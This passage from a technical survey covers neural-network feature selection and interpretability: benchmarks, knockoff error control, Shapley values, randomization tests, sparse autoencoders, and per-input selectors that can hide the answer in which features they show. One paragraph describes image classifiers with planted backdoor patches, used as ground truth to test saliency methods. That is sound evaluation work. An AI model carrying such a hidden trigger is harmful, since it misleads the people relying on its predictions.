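In the RING data, an example belongs to the positive class if two of its features place it on a ring. Each of these two features also carries some information on its own. In the XOR data, the class depends on whether two features lie on the same side of 0.5. Neither feature predicts the class alone, so the signal is purely an interaction. Two other data sets combine RING and XOR signals, and one of them adds two features with a roughly additive effect.

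The table shows the share of the $p$ relevant features that each method ranked in its top $p$, averaged over all numbers of features. The figures come from *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are*, the 2023 preprint of the benchmark. Besides LassoNet and random forests, the table includes TreeSHAP, which divides a forest's predictions among the features. It also includes mRMR, which selects features that are informative about the class but not about one another, and Relief, which compares each example with its nearest neighbours in the same class and the other class.

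| Method | RING | XOR | RING and XOR | RING, XOR and additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| TreeSHAP | 100.0% | 40.2% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| mRMR | 100.0% | 12.5% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| Relief | 40.2% | 72.7% | 37.1% | 43.9% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% |

LassoNet was the best method for the interaction-only signal, finding both XOR features at every size up to 512 features. Its average of 81.8% corresponds to finding both at 9 of the 11 sizes, so it found neither with 1,024 or 2,048 features. Most other methods got much worse with 128 or more features.

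Random forests are worse at XOR because a decision tree chooses one split at a time. Splitting on either relevant feature at 0.5 leaves both halves with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so the split looks useless. On RING, a single split on either relevant feature separates the classes a little.

The data contained enough information to identify the correct pair of features, even among 2,048. A computer could test all of the roughly 2.1 million possible pairs, and the correct one would classify all 1,000 examples perfectly, which no irrelevant pair could realistically do. Passemiers and colleagues therefore attribute the networks' failure with many features to how the weights were optimized.

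The results also depend on how researchers train the networks. In a fifth data set, seven features cause the response, directly or through other features. DeepPINK's top seven features included none of these in the preprint and an average of one in the published version. For the published version, the researchers reduced the default network's ridge penalty from 0.01 to 0.00001, among other changes. In both versions, they ranked DeepPINK's features without applying a knockoff threshold, so the benchmark does not test DeepPINK's error control.

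On this fifth data set, the score also depends on what counts as "relevant". TreeSHAP did best, with two of the seven causes in its top seven. If features that correlate with the response through a common cause also count, there are 81 relevant features, and TreeSHAP placed 13.4% of them in its top 81. Neither definition of "relevant" is equivalent to "non-null". A cause that acts only through other measured features is null given those features, so a method that correctly omitted it would score lower.

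Random forests also had the best average rank on 11 real data sets, with LassoNet second. But Passemiers and colleagues judged each method's selected features by the accuracy of a random forest trained on them, which may have favoured features that suit forests.

### Added features in real data

Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, took 12 real data sets and added random noise, noisy copies of real features or products of real features. Each method selected as many features as the original data had, and the researchers trained a new network on the selection. They included a method of their own, Deep Lasso, which adds the penalty

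$$\sum_j \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial X^{(j)}}\right\|_2$$

to training, where the vector for feature $j$ contains the slope of the error with respect to that feature at every example. Unlike adversarial training, this penalty pushes all of a feature's slopes towards zero together, which suits global selection.

The table shows average ranks (lower is better) when added features made up 75% of the total and the final model was a feedforward network. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and the single-feature test measures each feature's linear association with the response.

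| Method | Random noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |
| Single-feature test | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Group lasso, first layer | 4.41 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Adaptive group lasso | 4.33 | 4.92 | 2.67 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |

Random noise is easy enough to reject that the single-feature test did better than LassoNet. The same test failed on noisy copies, which correlate with the response almost as strongly as the originals. Like the bedside lactate reading, these copies are null but look relevant when tested alone. With products, both tree-based methods ranked slightly worse than no selection.

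Ranks can make small differences look large. On one physics data set with random noise added, every selection method led to an accuracy between 0.809 and 0.814, compared with 0.778 without selection. The ranking also depends on the final model. With a transformer and 50% random noise, random forests had an average rank of 1.75 and Deep Lasso 3.66. A product of features may predict better than the features themselves, so selecting it is not necessarily a mistake. The benchmark therefore measures how useful the selected features are for prediction, and only indirectly whether they are relevant.

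Networks had a clearer advantage on Madelon, an artificial data set with two classes and 500 features, 20 of them relevant. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues described earlier, four older methods without neural networks reached accuracies of 51.5% to 54.0%, hardly better than guessing, and using all the features gave 59.3%. LassoNet reached 70.2% and stochastic gates 72.3%. Liu and colleagues' own method, which accumulates the network's slopes throughout training, reached about 75% in both versions. Although it averages over training much as the ensembles of Gyawali and colleagues do, its accuracy varied more between runs than that of LassoNet or stochastic gates.

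### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Wydmański and Śmieja's 2025 test of GFSNetwork used the same three kinds of added features. When products made up half of the features, random forests had a median rank of 3, close to their average rank of 3.25 at the same proportion in the benchmark by Cherepanova and colleagues. Random forests may therefore do poorly with products only when products greatly outnumber the original features.

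In other recent tests, such as Liao and colleagues' 2026 simulations, researchers decide which features affect the response, so they can measure selection errors directly. Most are evaluating their own method, and the form of response they choose can favour some methods over others. *Validation-Free Sparse Learning* (2024), for example, builds its response from terms such as $10\,|x_2 - x_1|$. If the two features are independent and have the same distribution, each feature's positive and negative slopes cancel on average, so Sawaya's summed-slope score would tend to miss both.

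*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* compares its method with LassoNet on five nonlinear responses, each with five relevant features, and reports the false positive rate. That rate can be very low even when nearly half of the selected features are irrelevant, as in Luo and Halabi's simulations.

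## Whether the selected features describe the model or the data

Suppose the response is $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network trained on a small sample computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.3\,x_5.$$

The network learned the second term from a chance correlation in the training data. Feature 5 is null, so a knockoff filter that selects only feature 1 is correct about the response. But this selection doesn't accurately describe the network, because moving $x_5$ from −2 to 2 raises the prediction by 1.2.

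FDR control does not limit such errors, because the definition of a null feature involves only the features and the response. Suppose an analyst uses a lasso and knockoffs to select ten features, all relevant to the response, but the hospital's network failed to train and outputs the same number for every patient. The false discovery proportion is zero, yet none of the ten features affects the network's output. Even if the FDR were redefined in terms of the network, it would not reflect the omission of $x_5$, because it measures only wrong inclusions.

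### Crediting features that a model does not use

Researchers face the same choice when they explain predictions with Shapley values, which divide one prediction among the features. They compute these values by revealing the feature values one at a time, recording how much each changes the expected output, and averaging over all possible orders. The expected output depends on how they fill in the feature values not yet revealed. For interventional Shapley values, they ignore any dependence between known and unknown features, while for observational ones they draw the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones.

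Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where the two features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. For an input with both values equal to 1, the interventional values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The observational values average over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. Revealing $x_2$ first raises it to 0.9, and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.1. The averages are 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$, so the unused feature gets almost half the credit.

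*True to the Model or True to the Data?* uses health survey data on 25,535 people to show that observational Shapley values can credit a feature the model doesn't use. A linear model used four features, which did not include body-mass index, to predict death within five years. Body-mass index had an interventional Shapley value of zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with the features in the model. Such credit can be useful, for example when a lender removes a sensitive feature from a model but leaves others that can stand in for it.

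The paper's other two experiments favour different kinds of Shapley value. In a model of loan defaults, the researchers set each applicant's features to their averages one by one, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional order. For a linear model, this nearly follows from the formula, since a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average. In the other experiment, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso. Observational values identified more of the 40 genes, because a lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, while observational values share the credit across the group.

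*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. Neither kind of value detects null features the way the knockoff filter does. For example, an observational value would credit the bedside lactate reading even though that reading is null.

### What zero weights guarantee

A list of selected features describes a network most reliably when every omitted feature has only zero weights in the first layer. The omitted features then cannot affect the output for any input, including inputs unlike the training examples, regardless of how the data arose. Explanations based on sampled inputs cannot guarantee this, because the sample may miss the inputs for which a feature affects the output.

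An omitted feature has no effect on the prediction only if its weights are exactly zero and it has no other route to the output. A cutoff such as Dinh and Ho's 0.001 is not enough, because later layers can amplify the effect of small weights. Preprocessing can also create another route. For example, biologists often divide each gene's count by the total count for the sample, so a large count for an omitted gene lowers the values of all the other genes and can change the prediction.

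The guarantee also applies only to the network's calculation. The hospital network ignores the laboratory reading, but it still gives higher scores to patients with high laboratory readings because the bedside reading contains nearly the same information.

We can conclude much less when a feature stays in the network. The list of selected features for a network that computes $x_1 + 0.3x_5$ would be the same if the coefficient of $x_5$ were 0.0001 or −0.3, or if the network multiplied the two features instead of adding them.

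The guarantee applies to one network, which may not be the one in use. In the LassoNet benchmark, a new network was trained on only the 50 selected features, so it cannot depend on any others. But the list does not show which features a hospital's existing dense network uses. Training a sparse copy of the dense network shows only which features the copy uses, even if both are equally accurate.

Knockoff networks take both the original features and their knockoffs as inputs. To use DeepPINK itself for a new patient, the hospital would therefore have to generate knockoffs for that patient, and the prediction would depend on the random draw. The features that DeepPINK's filter drops also still have nonzero weights. For example, if the paired weights are 0.8 for a feature and 0.9 for its knockoff, the knockoff statistic is negative and the filter drops the feature, even though the network's output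 may depend heavily on it. If the analyst then trains a new network on the selected features alone, that network was not used in the test.

### Testing the output in place of the response

One fix is to replace $Y$ with the model's output $f(X)$ in the definition of a null feature. This would correctly count feature 5 in the opening example as relevant. But as Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) point out in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, this definition is useless for a dense network. Changing any feature changes the output at least slightly, so no feature is null, and a list of all 5,000 genes would have an FDR of zero.

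Burns and colleagues instead test one prediction at a time. They count a feature as important if the output is surprisingly high compared with the outputs after replacing that feature with uninformative values. Their interpretability randomization test (IRT) has four steps:

1. Compute the output $f(x)$ for the input of interest.
2. For feature $i$, draw $K$ replacement values from a chosen distribution $Q$, which may depend on the other features. Keep those features fixed and compute the outputs $f(\tilde x^{(1)}), \dots, f(\tilde x^{(K)})$.
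3. Compute the p-value
$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{k : f(\tilde x^{(k)}) \ge f(x)\}}{K + 1}.$$
4. Repeat this for every feature and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The same steps work for a group of features, such as a patch of an image. A two-sided version also detects features that lower the output.

Suppose the test uses 99 standard normal replacements per feature on an input to the opening network with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_5 = 0.1$. A replacement for $x_1$ is at least 3 only 0.13% of the time, so the p-value is usually 1/100. A replacement for $x_5$ is at least 0.1 about 46% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.47. The test would select $x_1$ but not $x_5$ for this input.

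However, a feature with a small effect can have a small p-value. If $x_5$ were 3, its p-value would also usually be 1/100, even with a coefficient of 0.0001, because replacing $x_5$ gives at least the original output exactly when the replacement value is at least 3.

If $Q$, the distribution the replacements are drawn from, were the feature's true distribution given the other features, the real value would be another draw from $Q$, and any selection would be a false discovery. The replacements therefore have to be less informative than real values but still realistic enough for the model to process normally.

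The IRT needs many replacements per feature, which is slow when a large generative model produces them. Burns and colleagues' faster one-shot feature test (OSFT) makes only one replacement per feature, computes the drop in output

$$z_i = f(x) - f(\tilde x_i),$$

and applies the knockoff+ rule to these drops. If a replacement is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, $z_i$ has a random sign. Unlike the IRT's p-value, $z_i$ also reflects the size of the effect.

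They tested both methods on a network that had learned to add the absolute values of 25 features. Each feature came from a normal distribution with mean 4 with probability 0.3, and otherwise from a distribution with a lower mean. Replacement values came from the lower distribution. The network uses all 25 features for every input, but a feature counted as important only if its value came from the higher distribution. They also tested a threshold model that takes 100 features in 50 pairs and adds an amount for each pair in which both features have absolute values of at least 3. The table gives the FDR, then the power, for one-sided tests with a target of 0.2.

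| Features | Model | IRT | OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Network | 0.139 / 0.979 | 0.212 / 0.962 |
| Correlated | Network | 0.129 / 0.716 | 0.142 / 0.611 |
| Independent | Threshold model | 0.002 / 0.393 | 0.006 / 0.836 |
| Correlated | Threshold model | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.073 / 0.025 |

Both tests worked well on the network. The IRT probably had low power on the threshold model because it used too few replacements. With $K = 100$, no p-value can be below 1/101, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects nothing unless about 5% of all features have p-values at or near this minimum. In the design with independent features, about 4.9% reach it on average, so the test would often select nothing.

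The OSFT's guarantee requires the $z_i$ to be independent. For several independent images, Burns and colleagues prove only that the FDR is at most the target times the largest number of patches in any image. They applied the test to an image classifier with 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 photographs and a target of 0.2. At least one photograph must have had five or more patches, so the bound is at least 100%, which any FDR satisfies.

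The test selected 72 of these patches, and many contained the object the classifier had predicted. A generative model filled in each removed patch, and some odd selections came from its mistakes. In a photograph of an airship, an unrealistic fill in an empty part of the sky lowered the predicted probability from 0.970 to 0.811, and the test selected that piece of sky. Moving automatically chosen patches by one pixel also changed the results. On average, 75% of the patches selected in either of two such runs were selected in both.

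*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects tests of this kind with Shapley values. For example, its test can assess whether a patient's age affects the prediction once blood pressure and weight are known. The test keeps the known features at their real values, samples the others from their distribution given the known ones, and compares the model's outputs with and without the real age.

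If revealing the age raises a predicted probability by $\gamma$ on average, the expected p-value is at most $1 - \gamma$ with many random draws. One can therefore expect a significant result at the 5% level only if $\gamma$ is above 0.95. If $\gamma$ is below −0.22, one should not expect a significant result, and values in between support neither conclusion. For a test that combines all possible sets of known features, the bound is $2(1 - \phi)$, where $\phi$ is the Shapley value. The highest Shapley value in Teneggi and colleagues' medical example is 0.35, which gives a bound of 1.3, and this is uninformative because a p-value cannot exceed 1.

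These bounds apply when each comparison uses a single random filling. If the analyst averages over enough fillings, any positive $\gamma$, even 0.0001, gives the smallest possible p-value. So, as with the IRT, a very small p-value can accompany a negligible effect.

### Keeping, removing and retraining

Researchers can also measure faithfulness directly by changing the inputs and comparing the outputs. One test keeps the selected features and replaces all the others. For the hospital patient aged 70 with a bedside reading of 6, the score does not depend on age, so the reading is sufficient for this prediction. The opposite test replaces the selected features and keeps the rest, to check whether the selected features are necessary. The result depends on the replacement value, since changing the reading to 1 lowers the score to 35%, but changing it to 5 leaves the score at 90%.

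The two tests can disagree when features are redundant. Suppose another network outputs a high score if either lactate reading is above 4. If a patient has two high readings, keeping either one is enough to produce a high score, but replacing only one doesn't change the score. The replacement test shows that the network uses lactate only when both readings are replaced. Replacement can also create combinations that never occur, such as a laboratory reading of 1 with a bedside reading of 6. The output for such an input accurately describes the network's behaviour but may be irrelevant to any real patient.

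The result also depends on whether the tester measures outputs or accuracy. In the opening example, replacing $x_5$ with its average of 0 changes the predictions, which shows that the network uses $x_5$. The replacement also lowers the mean squared error by 0.09, so a tester who measured only accuracy would conclude that $x_5$ is useless, which is true of the data. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of examples, so similar accuracy does not imply similar outputs.

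A third test removes the selected features from the data and trains a new network. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, since the new network is trained without those features, but it measures whether the other features can replace the lost information. If the hospital network is retrained without the bedside reading, it can use the laboratory reading and predict at least as well, even though the original network depended on the bedside reading. A fall in accuracy shows that the removed features contain information the others lack, but not that the original network used it. If each input has its own mask, the new network may also learn from the shape of the mask.

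### Selecting internal features

A column in a table of patients means the same thing for every patient, but a pixel in a fixed position may show fur in one photograph and sky in another. Selecting the same pixels for every image therefore explains little about most image classifiers, and the same is true of word positions in text. Researchers can instead select among the values that a network computes internally.

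Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the last layer of trained networks sparse. In their ImageNet classifier, this layer computes a weighted sum of 2,048 internal features for each class. They left the earlier layers unchanged and refitted the last one with a combination of lasso and ridge penalties, which left 20 to 30 features per class.

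They also ran keep-only and removal tests on the internal features with the largest weights, using the top ten for images and the top five for text. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Last layer | All internal features | Only the top ones | Only the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
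| Ten types of scene | Dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Ten types of scene | Sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Film reviews | Dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Film reviews | Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

With a dense layer, the largest weights can be misleading. For film reviews, the top five internal features alone gave an accuracy close to guessing, and removing them barely reduced the network's accuracy. For scenes, the top ten were sufficient but unnecessary. With a sparse layer, the top features were both nearly sufficient and necessary. For scenes and reviews, this is probably because hardly any other features had nonzero weights, so the result follows from the zero-weight guarantee.

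To test whether people understand sparse layers better than dense ones, Wong and colleagues showed annotators visualizations of five internal features for an unnamed class, with their weights. The annotators then chose which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. They were right in 63.02% of cases for sparse layers and 35.61% for dense ones, while guessing would give 33.33%. The model's own ratings determined the correct answer, so the study measures understanding of the model rather than knowledge of the objects. But the higher accuracy was for the sparse model, which is a different model from the original.

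The sparse layers also revealed a problem in a toxic-comment classifier. Its developers had retrained it to stop treating words for social groups as signs of toxicity, but many of the internal features that counted against toxicity responded to such words. Wong and colleagues confirmed this by adding "christianity" to toxic comments, which lowered one comment's score from 0.52 to 0.49 and changed its classification to non-toxic. This test of the output is stronger evidence than the visualizations, although it used the version of the classifier with a sparse layer.

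Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, object that a retrained sparse model no longer explains the original's predictions. Their method prunes the network separately for each image. It makes many slightly altered versions of the image and records the inputs $X_i$ and outputs $Y_i$ of every layer $i$. It then looks for sparse weights $W$ that minimize

$$\|W X_i - Y_i\|_2^2,$$

so each pruned layer does nearly the same as the original on this image. A standard explanation method, such as a saliency map, then runs on the pruned network. The full version takes over 16 minutes per image, and the fastest takes about 3 seconds.

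Moakhar and colleagues used a network with planted backdoors, in which a small patch such as a heart emoji causes a particular misclassification, so that they would know the right answer. Pruning reduced the average error of ten saliency methods from 8.99% to 3.45%. In a user study, people identified the part of the image that had influenced the network in 69.8% of cases with pruning and 56.7% without it. But a planted patch is an unusually clear cause, and the researchers also used such patches to tune how much to prune each layer. They report improvements on ordinary images too, where they measured how the original model's confidence changed as they added or removed the most salient pixels.

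### Error control for sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, much work on language models has used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activations as a combination of a few directions from a learned collection of thousands. Each direction is called a latent, and its activation is how much of it is present in a given text. With so many latents, some will correlate with any given behaviour by chance.

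In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) uses knockoffs to test the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The knockoff+ rule, applied with knockoffs for normally distributed features and a lasso-penalized classifier, selected 129 latents at a target FDR of 0.1. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

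The response here is the label that people gave the sentence, not the language model's output, so a selected latent may contain information about sentiment that the model never uses. The 383 unselected latents are not necessarily null, since some may have effects too weak to detect.

The error control is also doubtful. One of the selected latents is active for only 5.2% of the sentences and exactly zero for the rest, while a normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero. The swap property therefore fails, as it did for the HIV mutations. Because the method selects the latents with the largest statistics, some separation between the selected latents and the others is inevitable. Enkhbayar nevertheless treats the fact that the selected latents' statistics are 5.4 times as large as evidence of a real separation. The paper does not measure the actual FDR, which it could have done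 with simulated labels.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Their theoretical analysis suggests that latents selected because they are more active during reasoning may respond to surface cues that accompany it.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compare feature selection based on activations with the effects of interventions. Data on activations and outputs cannot determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in a direction that never occurs in the data. In their simplest example, two internal values are always equal and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first value gives a slope of 1, but changing that value alone has no effect on the output.

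Because researchers have the whole network, they can compute the slope of the output directly. Guo and colleagues predict an intervention's effect by multiplying each change in activation by the corresponding slope and adding up the results. They tested this method on four language models by removing, one at a time, latents selected by an importance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The slopes predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear regression on activations. The regression used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no effect for latents that were active only earlier. Guo and colleagues count those predictions as wrong, which helps explain why the regression did worse than chance.

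In one example, the ranking of latents did not match their effects. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results. Slopes describe only small changes. When an intervention added five times a latent's highest observed activation, the predictions based on slopes were badly wrong for most latents.

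Researchers can also apply error control to interventions. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) compares runs of a model with and without each latent and turns the differences into e-values. It then selects latents with the same rule that Ren and Barber use to combine knockoff runs. The FDR guarantee holds under any dependence between latents, and researchers can stop collecting data at any time without losing it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly protects researchers who repeatedly check their results while testing an explanation. Such tests still need a minimum effect size, because removing almost any active latent will change a dense network's output slightly.

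*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) distinguishes candidate, validated and causal latents. A candidate latent correlates with a concept. It becomes validated if the association holds on new data and against matched controls. A validated latent counts as causal only if it also passes intervention tests, which check whether the model needs the latent and whether adding it changes the output in the expected direction.

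A reliable effect from changing a latent does not show that the autoencoder has found the network's own units of computation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders while holding the directions or the activation patterns at or near random starting values. These scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of whether changing latents edits the model's knowledge as intended, compared with 0.72. In simulated data with 3,200 known directions of varying frequency, three of four standard designs recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Error control can limit false claims about which of an autoencoder's latents affect the output, but it cannot recover directions that the network uses and the autoencoder missed.

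## Features selected separately for each input

A global list has to include every feature that matters for any example, so it cannot show which of them affected a particular prediction. In the hospital example, age is on the list but did not affect the score of the patient with a bedside reading of 6.

A single list can also make the prediction problem harder. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, give an example with ten samples and the response

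$$y = \begin{cases} -2x_1 + x_2 - 0.5x_3 & \text{in group 1,} \\ -0.5x_3 + x_4 - 2x_5 & \text{in group 2.} \end{cases}$$

The data do not record which group a sample belongs to. A global selection must keep all five features, although each response depends on only three. Several strong standard models failed to learn this function from the ten samples, but a network that selects features separately for each sample learned it.

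### A selector and a predictor

These methods usually train two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector receives all the features of an example and chooses some of them. The predictor receives the chosen values, with every other position blanked out, and predicts the response. After training, selecting features for a new example takes a single pass through the selector.

L2X (short for Learning to Explain), the method of Chen and colleagues, explains a model that already exists. The response $y$ is therefore that model's output, and training requires no labels. The user fixes the number of features, $k$. The goal is to maximize the mutual information between the selected features and the output, which is too hard to compute directly, so L2X maximizes a lower bound (up to a constant),

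$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S)\big],$$

where $q$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the output after receiving the selected values $x_S$.

Choosing features is a discrete step with no slope, the same difficulty that stochastic gates address in global selection. In L2X, the selector gives each feature a probability $p_i$, and the method turns these into smooth random weights

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad G_i = -\log(-\log u_i),$$

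where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose three features have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise terms $G_i$ are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05. At 0.1, which Chen and colleagues use, the first weight differs from 1 by less than a millionth. L2X draws $k$ such sets of weights and gives each feature the largest of its $k$ weights, so at most about $k$ features get through. Since the weights vary smoothly with the selector's output, gradients can pass from the predictor back to the selector.

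INVASE, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each feature its own switch $s_j$, which is on with a probability set by the selector. As *Have We Learned to Explain?* describes it, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S) - \log b(y \mid x) - \lambda\,|S|\big],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of selected features. Because INVASE penalizes this number instead of fixing it, some examples can have longer lists than others. The switches are strictly on or off, so INVASE estimates the selector's gradient by sampling masks and making the high-scoring ones more likely, like the image mask generator described earlier.

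Such estimates are noisy. The baseline network $b$, which receives all the features, reduces the noise. For an example that is hard for any model, two masks might give log-probabilities of −3.0 and −3.1. Subtracting a baseline of −2.9 leaves −0.1 and −0.2, so the difficulty of the example no longer dominates the update. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient, because the baseline does not depend on the mask.

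Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a film-review classifier by selecting ten words from each review. The classifier's prediction from these words alone matched its prediction from the full review in over 90% of cases. The judgments of people who read only the ten words matched the classifier's prediction on 84.4% of reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole review.

### Gates that depend on the input or its context

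In Yang and colleagues' method, a gating network computes the stochastic gate parameters $\mu_d$ from each example's features. A prediction network receives the gated features, and the two networks are trained together. Because this produces a new model, its selections do not explain an existing one. The penalty includes the expected number of open gates and the squared difference between the gates of similar examples. Without the second term, two nearly identical patients could get very different lists of selected features.

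The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each method identified the relevant features. On four synthetic classification problems, their locally sparse network scored between 0.86 and 0.98, L2X between 0.25 and 0.80, and INVASE between 0.54 and 0.70. Prediction accuracy differed much less. On the third problem, L2X classified 87% of examples correctly with an F1 score of 0.25, while the locally sparse network classified 89% correctly with a score of 0.93. Accurate predictions from a selector and predictor are therefore weak evidence that the selector chose the right features.

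In *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates*, Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2023) make the gates depend only on context variables, such as a patient's age or sex, so all patients with the same context get the same list of features. One example task is to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s at various rotations. For upright digits, the pixels near the top are the most informative. Global gates select almost all the pixels that matter at any angle, so their selection mostly reflects the fact that the digits rotate. Context-dependent gates select a smaller set of pixels for each angle, and this set rotates with the digit.

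A gating network can reproduce global gates by ignoring the context, so with unlimited data the best context-dependent model does at least as well as the best model with global gates. The gating network can also select features for contexts that did not occur in training, such as a new angle, but these selections are not guaranteed to be right.

### How a selection can carry the answer

Suppose a selector and a predictor have to classify images into two classes, 0 and 1, and pixels A and B contain only noise. The selector receives the whole image, works out the class from the other pixels, and shows the predictor only pixel A for class 1 and only pixel B for class 0. The predictor learns to output 1 when A is visible and 0 when B is visible, so it classifies every image correctly. But a person who reads the selection as an explanation would wrongly conclude that a noise pixel determined the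 class.

The loss does not discourage this solution, and a penalty on the number of selected features encourages it. Jethani and colleagues prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the features determine the class exactly and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector under such a penalty never selects more than one feature. When the class is uncertain, the pattern of selected positions can also encode a probability. Twenty positions allow more than a million patterns, enough to specify a probability to six decimal places without using any feature's value.

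Selectors are especially likely to omit features that decide which rule applies. In the hospital example, a selector can pass the predictor nothing when the bedside reading is above 4 and only the patient's age otherwise. The predictor outputs 90% when it receives nothing and half the age when it receives an age, so it reproduces every score exactly. The bedside reading influences every prediction but appears in no patient's list. Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control-flow features and prove that the penalized objective favours omitting them.

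A per-input list therefore lacks a global selection's guarantee that unselected features have zero weight. A hidden feature cannot reach the predictor directly, but it can still affect the output by changing which features are selected. For example, if a 70-year-old patient's bedside reading fell from 6 to 1, the selector would switch to showing the predictor the patient's age, and the score would drop from 90% to 35%.

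The information-theoretic argument for L2X does not rule this out. It evaluates a selection by the probability of $y$ given the selected values, treating the positions as fixed in advance. A predictor trained together with the selector learns the probability of $y$ given both the values and the fact that the selector chose those positions. In the example with pixels A and B, the first probability is 1/2 and the second is 1. Yang and colleagues also train the two networks in their locally sparse model together, so it has the same weakness in principle, although its high F1 scores suggest that this did little harm on the synthetic problems.

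### Training on random subsets

To detect such selections, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X. They hide each feature at random with probability one half during training, so the evaluator can learn about the class only from the values of the visible features, not from their positions. Given the selection in the pixel example, it would predict the correct class half the time.

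They applied it to handwritten digits, where a network using all the pixels had an accuracy of 97.8%. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that figure.

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

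L2X identified ten digits with 96.0% accuracy using only one pixel per image. The evaluator's accuracy was 11.4%, which is close to guessing, so nearly all the information was in the pixel's position. But the evaluator never trained on images with anything like a single visible pixel. Each of the 784 pixels had a 50% chance of being shown, so its training images almost always had between 350 and 434 visible pixels. Jethani and colleagues report that the evaluator agreed well with separate models trained for each subset, but nobody can train a model for every subset of 784 pixels.

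REAL-X, their remedy, trains its predictor on random subsets of the features, as the evaluator does, and the selector learns to choose features that work well with that predictor. In the hospital example, a predictor trained this way and given only a patient's age would predict an average risk for that age, so the selector would have to include the bedside reading to do better. BASE-X uses the same gradient method and penalty but trains its predictor together with the selector, so the gap between 56.9% and 86.7% is probably due to the random subsets.

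On chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists then ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they provided enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. These rankings measure how useful the visible regions are to a doctor, not whether a classifier uses the same regions.

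### A definition of encoding

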